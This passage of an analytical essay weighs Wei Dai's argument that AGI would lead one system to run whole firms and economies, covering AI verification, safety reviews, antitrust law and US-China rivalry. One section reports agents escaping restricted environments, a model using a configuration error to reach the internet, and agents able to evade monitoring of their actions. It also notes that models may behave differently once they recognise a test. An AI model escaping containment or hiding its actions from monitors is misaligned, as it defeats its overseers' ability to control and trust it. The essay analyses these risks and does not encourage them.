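This reply explains how AI could come to run most of a firm, but not why a single AI would do so, since departments could choose different suppliers. Gradual delegation also gives the owner time to discover faults and limit what the system controls. Gradual delegation is most dangerous when the faults appear only after the system controls a great deal.

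Competition could overcome caution too. If a hundred firms each accept a 10% chance of ruin in exchange for a 30% gain, about ninety survive, and a more careful firm then has to compete with them. Their success will also make the risk look smaller than it was. Countries that fear their rivals may reason the same way.

### How far anyone can verify an AI's aims

The risk may also shrink as verification improves. Developers can put thousands of copies of an AI through staged situations, as Shulman proposed, and inspect their internal activity, which no employer can do with a person. If *n* independent tests show no disloyal act, developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or one in a thousand after 3,000 tests. But that limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. No test gives a system real control of an economy, and a model that recognises a test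 may behave differently elsewhere.

Outside reviews show that verification is still difficult. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a later Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

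Anthropic gave METR much more access later that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

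Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. A developer can use its secret evidence to decide how far to trust its own AI, but a government or customer has to accept much of that evidence without checking it.

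### Restraint and delegation in 2026

AI companies know more than most people about the faults of their systems, and they have a lot to gain from delegating to them. Their conduct in 2026 is therefore some evidence of how people weigh those faults against the gains.

OpenAI paused or delayed training several times. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and on 18 August it was still delaying its largest planned training run. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again.

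The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported separately that agents could have prevented hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

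These pauses show that evidence of misbehaviour can change what a company does. But they were a small sacrifice compared with permanently giving up central control. If effective output triples every year, as in the earlier example, a 25-day delay means forgoing about 8% growth, and OpenAI lost less than that because it stopped only part of its work. It also acted after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A suspicion about what an AI might do years later, without any such incident, would probably have less effect.

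Delegation grew quickly over the same period. According to Anthropic's September figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

METR's November assessment describes a more modest role for the AI. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, but that figure comes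 from informal polls and interviews and is hard to reconcile with the company progressing only about twice as fast. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing this assessment. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a widely cited index of AI models, while OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The companies restricted particular models and uses but kept delegating more of their own work to AI. This fits the prediction that control passes to AI one task at a time. However, delegating research inside an AI company is a much smaller step than handing over an economy, and several competing companies are delegating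 to different systems.

### Distrust of the AI and distrust of its principal

People may refuse to give an AI control because they fear that it won't obey its principal, or because they fear how its principal would use it. An AGI that served a supreme leader, as Dai imagined, could be perfectly loyal and still endanger everyone else.

Better verification reduces the fear of a disloyal AI, but it gives people more reason to fear a ruler who has a loyal one. Rulers have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire and officials who might delay an order, and company owners depend on employees in a similar way. Suppose a factory owner tells 200 employees to hide a chemical leak, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 87%, compared with zero if she gives the same order to 200 copies of an AI that always obeys her.

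The two kinds of distrust also affect different people. An owner who doubts that her AI is aligned has a reason not to hand it control, because she would suffer if it were misaligned. She is much less likely to doubt herself. The people with reason to distrust her are employees, minority shareholders or citizens, who may have no say in the decision. Doubts about alignment could therefore restrain a dictator who feared losing power to his own AI, but only until he could verify that it was loyal.

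Other people could ask for an AI that refuses unlawful orders or needs several people to approve important actions. They could also insist that separate institutions have their own AIs to check one another. These safeguards would bring back some of the conflicting aims that Dai wanted to remove. If a parliament's AI audits a president's AI, the two serve different principals and may withhold information from each other, like the copies that bargained over the van. A leader who trusts his own AI gains little from accepting such safeguards, so other people would need enough power to insist on them before he hands over control.

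## Whether abundance or law would weaken the pressure to centralise

Citizens who stopped their own government from handing control to one system would still live alongside countries that had done it. Dai's last step is that those countries would outcompete the rest. He could be wrong if people became so rich that they no longer minded being outcompeted, or if the law kept production divided among many owners.

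### Richer but falling behind

If AGI made everyone far richer, a country might not need the extra output that central control could bring. Voters with good homes, good medical care and plenty of free time might see little reason to give up independent firms for 30% more output. People in rich countries already forgo some income for other things they value. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, which is one reason they earn less.

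This objection works only if extra income loses its value quickly. With logarithmic utility, a 30% rise is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so wealth alone would never make voters indifferent to it. But if wellbeing has a maximum, and each doubling of a person's income halves the distance to it, a 30% rise would be worth only 1/380 as much to someone whose income had already grown 380-fold, while her vote might matter to her as much as before.

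The reply is that military strength, status and claims on scarce resources depend on how a country compares with others. Take two economies of equal size. One puts its production under a single AGI and doubles in size every 12 months, while the other keeps independent firms and doubles every 14 months. After *t* years, the faster economy is 2^(*t*/7) times as large as the slower one, so the ratio doubles every seven years. The last column of the table assumes that the faster country spends 3% of its output on its armed forces.

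| Years | Slower country's output, compared with the start | Its share of the two countries' output | Share of its output needed to match its rival's military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | about 20 times | 38% | 5% |
| 10 | about 380 times | 27% | 8% |
| 20 | about 145,000 times | 12% | 22% |

After ten years, the slower country is about 380 times richer than when it started, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from 50% to about 27%. If both countries spend the same fraction of their output bidding for a fixed number of seabed mines, the slower one gets about 27% of them.

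Fast growth could also create new kinds of scarcity. If energy use rose in step with output, a thousandfold increase would produce more waste heat than the Earth could shed without becoming dangerously hot. Countries would then have to divide a fixed allowance of heat, and those with larger economies would have more power to demand a large share.

But abundance also makes it easier for the slower country to defend itself. After ten years it could match its rival's military budget with 8% of its output and still have about 350 times its original output left for everything else. It might not have to match the budget if it had allies or nuclear weapons. The burden would become heavy only after decades of growth at these rates, which neither economy could sustain. And if central control brought a one-off gain of 30% instead of faster growth, the slower country's share would fall to 43% and stay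 there.

So the abundance objection is strongest for a country that has secure borders and cares mainly about how its people live, and weakest for one whose government wants to lead the world regardless of how rich its citizens are.

### What countries compete on

In the discussion under Dai's post, Shah asked what countries were competing on, and what would make the less efficient ones vanish. A firm that loses money eventually closes, but a country with a weak economy usually survives, as North Korea has for decades beside a far richer South Korea. The one peaceful way Shah could see for efficiency to matter was that voters might replace a government that delivered too little. But governments would then compete to please voters, and he thought an AGI that helped them do so probably wouldn't be too dangerous. He was more worried about politicians who only appear to please voters until they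 have enough power to serve themselves.

Dai answered that countries were ultimately competing to colonise the universe, or at least to be among the powers with a say in its future. Without a war, less efficient countries would survive, but with a shrinking share of resources and less and less bargaining power.

Shah replied that such a distant prize would influence governments only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument, and trusted it enough to act on it. Nothing would eliminate the governments that didn't, so he saw no reason to expect anything like natural selection.

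Dai accepted that he had oversimplified. He expected more ordinary pressures to centralise before any competition for the universe, which would come last, when everyone already understood what was at stake. Authoritarian governments would tend to centralise anyway, and some other countries lack strong laws against concentrated ownership. Leaders and voters also want prestige and diplomatic and military power, and countries may fight. The only opposing force he saw was political resistance in some countries, and he wrote that "we might as well ignore them" if they fell far behind.

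Shah is more convincing than Dai on selection. In peacetime, the closest thing to selection is countries copying one another's successes and investors moving their money to wherever it grows fastest. But investors might hesitate to send money to a government that had just nationalised everything. Dai's revised argument doesn't need selection, because leaders who want power and prestige may centralise before anyone forces them to. But he is too quick to dismiss the countries that hold out against centralising. Even if they had little influence on the far future, hundreds of millions of people might live in them under governments they chose.

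Selection would be much stronger if countries could conquer or disarm one another. In a passage Dai quoted, Shulman warned that competition might make countries drop their bans on superorganisms. He added that a country with a large enough lead could disarm the others, and that a society dominated by superorganisms might be much more willing to risk massive casualties. He also thought a ban might be hard to enforce even at home, because the police might have to be emulations too, perhaps organised as superorganisms to keep their values stable.

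Shulman was considering economies that double in weeks. If one country doubled every three weeks and an equal rival every three and a half, the rival's share of their combined output would fall from 50% to about 15% within a year. Its voters would barely have time to notice the problem, debate it and change the law. With the slower rates in the table, the same fall would take more than 17 years.

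### Mergers between different industries

Law might keep production divided inside a country even if its leaders wanted to catch up with a rival. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. Dai suspected that this leaves a gap, arguing that a merger of existing monopolies in different industries technically does neither, because the companies never competed and each was already a monopoly. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would be enough to stop such mergers, but said he would want to ask a lawyer or social scientist.

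A European case has since tested the question. Booking Holdings has close to 70% of the European market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies. In 2021 it agreed to buy Etraveli, which specialises in flights, for about €1.63 billion. The European Commission blocked the purchase in 2023, and the EU's General Court (2026) upheld the decision in September 2026.

The judges found errors in the Commission's figures and accepted that the purchase might add only a few tenths of a percentage point to Booking's share of the hotel market. They still found that it would harm competition. Flights were one of the few ways of reaching hotel customers that Booking didn't yet dominate, and rival agencies would have struggled to build the same combination. The Commission only had to show that the merger would prolong an already low level of competition, not that it would make competition worse.

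Booking also claimed that the merger would benefit customers. According to the law firm Weil (2026), the court agreed with the Commission that gains for people who book flights couldn't offset harm to hotels and their guests, because too few people belonged to both groups. This reasoning is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to expand across an economy, since joining two industries may produce savings in one and harm in the other.

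So Dai's reading is wrong for Europe, at least where two industries share customers. But the ruling doesn't mean regulators will block most such deals. British and American authorities had both cleared the Booking purchase before the Commission blocked it. By Weil's count, this was only the Commission's eleventh prohibition in a decade, against around 3,500 approvals. Companies avoid proposing mergers they expect regulators to reject, though, so these numbers understate how many mergers the law prevents.

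American regulators have a similar theory but less support from the courts. Guideline 6 of the two federal agencies' 2023 merger guidelines covers mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the guidelines reflect the agencies' policy and don't bind courts. According to Wenzel, a lawyer, "entrenchment" is a new name for an old idea that American courts and the agencies had long disregarded. Dai, writing in 2019, was therefore closer to the truth about American practice.

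The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, though The Global Legal Post describes its enforcers as pragmatic and friendly to deals. They still act when direct competitors merge. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pressed a struggling Ohio hospital to look for other buyers when a local competitor wanted to take it over, and that the competitor's deal collapsed.

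The mergers most likely to escape these rules may be the ones with the least to gain. If the boat monopoly in the earlier example bought a hotel monopoly, regulators would find it hard to show that one business protected the other, but the merger wouldn't correct the price of engines either. A merger with the engine monopoly would save more and raise more concern. Afterwards, a newcomer who wanted to sell boats would have to buy engines from a rival boat maker or enter both industries at once. But the companies would have an unusually good defence, because their merger would make boats cheaper.

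### Pressure to relax the rules

Dai expected countries to relax their legal limits on company size once AGI made giant companies efficient. Europe has already begun to relax its rules.

In late 2026 the EU was about to adopt its biggest overhaul of merger guidelines in more than two decades, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. The aim is to let European companies grow large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. In 2019 the Commission had blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the companies had presented as a way to compete with China's CRRC. The new guidelines would give companies more room to argue that size brings investment, innovation and resilience. Airbus, Leonardo and Thales are making that case for a joint satellite business.

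Europe's experience also bears on the abundance objection, because wealth hasn't made European leaders indifferent to falling behind. Europe is rich by historical standards and has for years accepted slower growth than the United States. But in 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned that it risked losing the economic strength to pay for its welfare states and rising defence costs.

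Companies will still have to show that the benefits of a merger reach the customers it would otherwise harm. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft guidelines also list the entrenchment of a dominant position among the harms regulators should look for. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* quotes the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, as saying that the purpose of preventing "an accumulation of power that can be abused" is unchanged. The direction of the change supports Dai, though it falls far short of allowing one company to run everything.

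US antitrust agencies have become more dependent on the president. The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left in February 2026 amid reports of clashes with the White House over the division's independence. A president who wanted a national champion in AI could therefore change how the agencies enforce merger law without asking Congress to amend the law. Congress could hold hearings, and state governments and private parties could still sue.

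### Growing without a merger

A company run by copies of an AGI might never need to buy another company. It could open a bank, a shipping line and a chain of clinics by making more copies, so merger law wouldn't apply. AI companies already look for ways around merger review. According to The National Law Review, they are trying licensing deals, alliances and "acqui-hires", in which one company hires another's staff instead of buying it.

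Other laws deal with companies that are already dominant. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation in the United States, and Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Neither makes size itself illegal. A company can lawfully become a monopoly by winning every customer with a better product, as Dai's giant company might.

The EU published new guidelines on Article 102 in September 2026. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) explains that they treat a group of connected products as a possible source of dominance and make it a separate kind of abuse for a dominant platform to favour its own products. This could affect the efficient internal prices that Dai describes. If the merged boat company gave its own boatyard free engines but charged an independent boatyard 50 for each, the independent yard could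 reasonably complain of unfair treatment.

But competition law mostly examines one market at a time, so it is better at preventing one company from owning the whole economy than at preventing a very small number from owning it between them. Under the new EU guidelines, a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant in it. Three companies could therefore each hold a third of every market in Europe without any of them being clearly dominant, though regulators could act if the three coordinated their prices.

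### Nationalisation

Nationalisation, the final step of Dai's argument, avoids competition law because governments carry it out instead of companies. Merger review exists to protect competition, and a legislature that takes over an industry has usually decided to do without competition there. EU treaties let each member state choose between public and private ownership, although state-owned companies generally have to follow the competition rules.

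Governments face other legal limits. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

Compensating owners might be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which owners receive 30 in profits. The government takes over every business and gives the owners bonds that pay the same 30 a year for ever. If central control then raises output to 130, the government can pay the owners and still have an extra 30 a year for everyone else. If output did not rise, taxpayers would still owe the former owners 30 a year.

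The main barrier is therefore political, and it varies greatly between countries. Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from gaining too much power, and pointed out that one AGI could control a whole economy only if the government agreed. He didn't think this was necessarily dangerous in a democracy whose voters could still remove the government, but he feared that the government would gain power and escape their control, for example by using AI propaganda good enough to win every election. Law protects people least in this case, because the government that centralises the economy also writes the laws and appoints those who enforce them.

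### Rivalry between states in 2026

Dealings between the United States and China over AI in 2026 suggest how much relative position matters to governments. At a summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The first meeting is due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

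The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. So the American government accepted a shared limit on how it uses AI while trying to keep its lead in making it.

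These events count against the idea that wealth makes governments stop caring about their rivals. The United States and China have the two largest economies, and the average American is several times richer than a century ago. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. If Chan is right, a government's willingness to cooperate depends partly on whether it believes it is ahead.

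Rivals can still agree to restraints that don't change their relative positions. If both armies keep people involved in major decisions, both may react more slowly, but neither gains on the other as long as both comply. Two countries could similarly agree to keep their firms independent. Such a promise might be easier to check than a limit on AI research, because nationalised factories are hard to hide. But Chan, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considered "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Without an agreement, a country that kept its firms independent would bear the resulting disadvantage alone.
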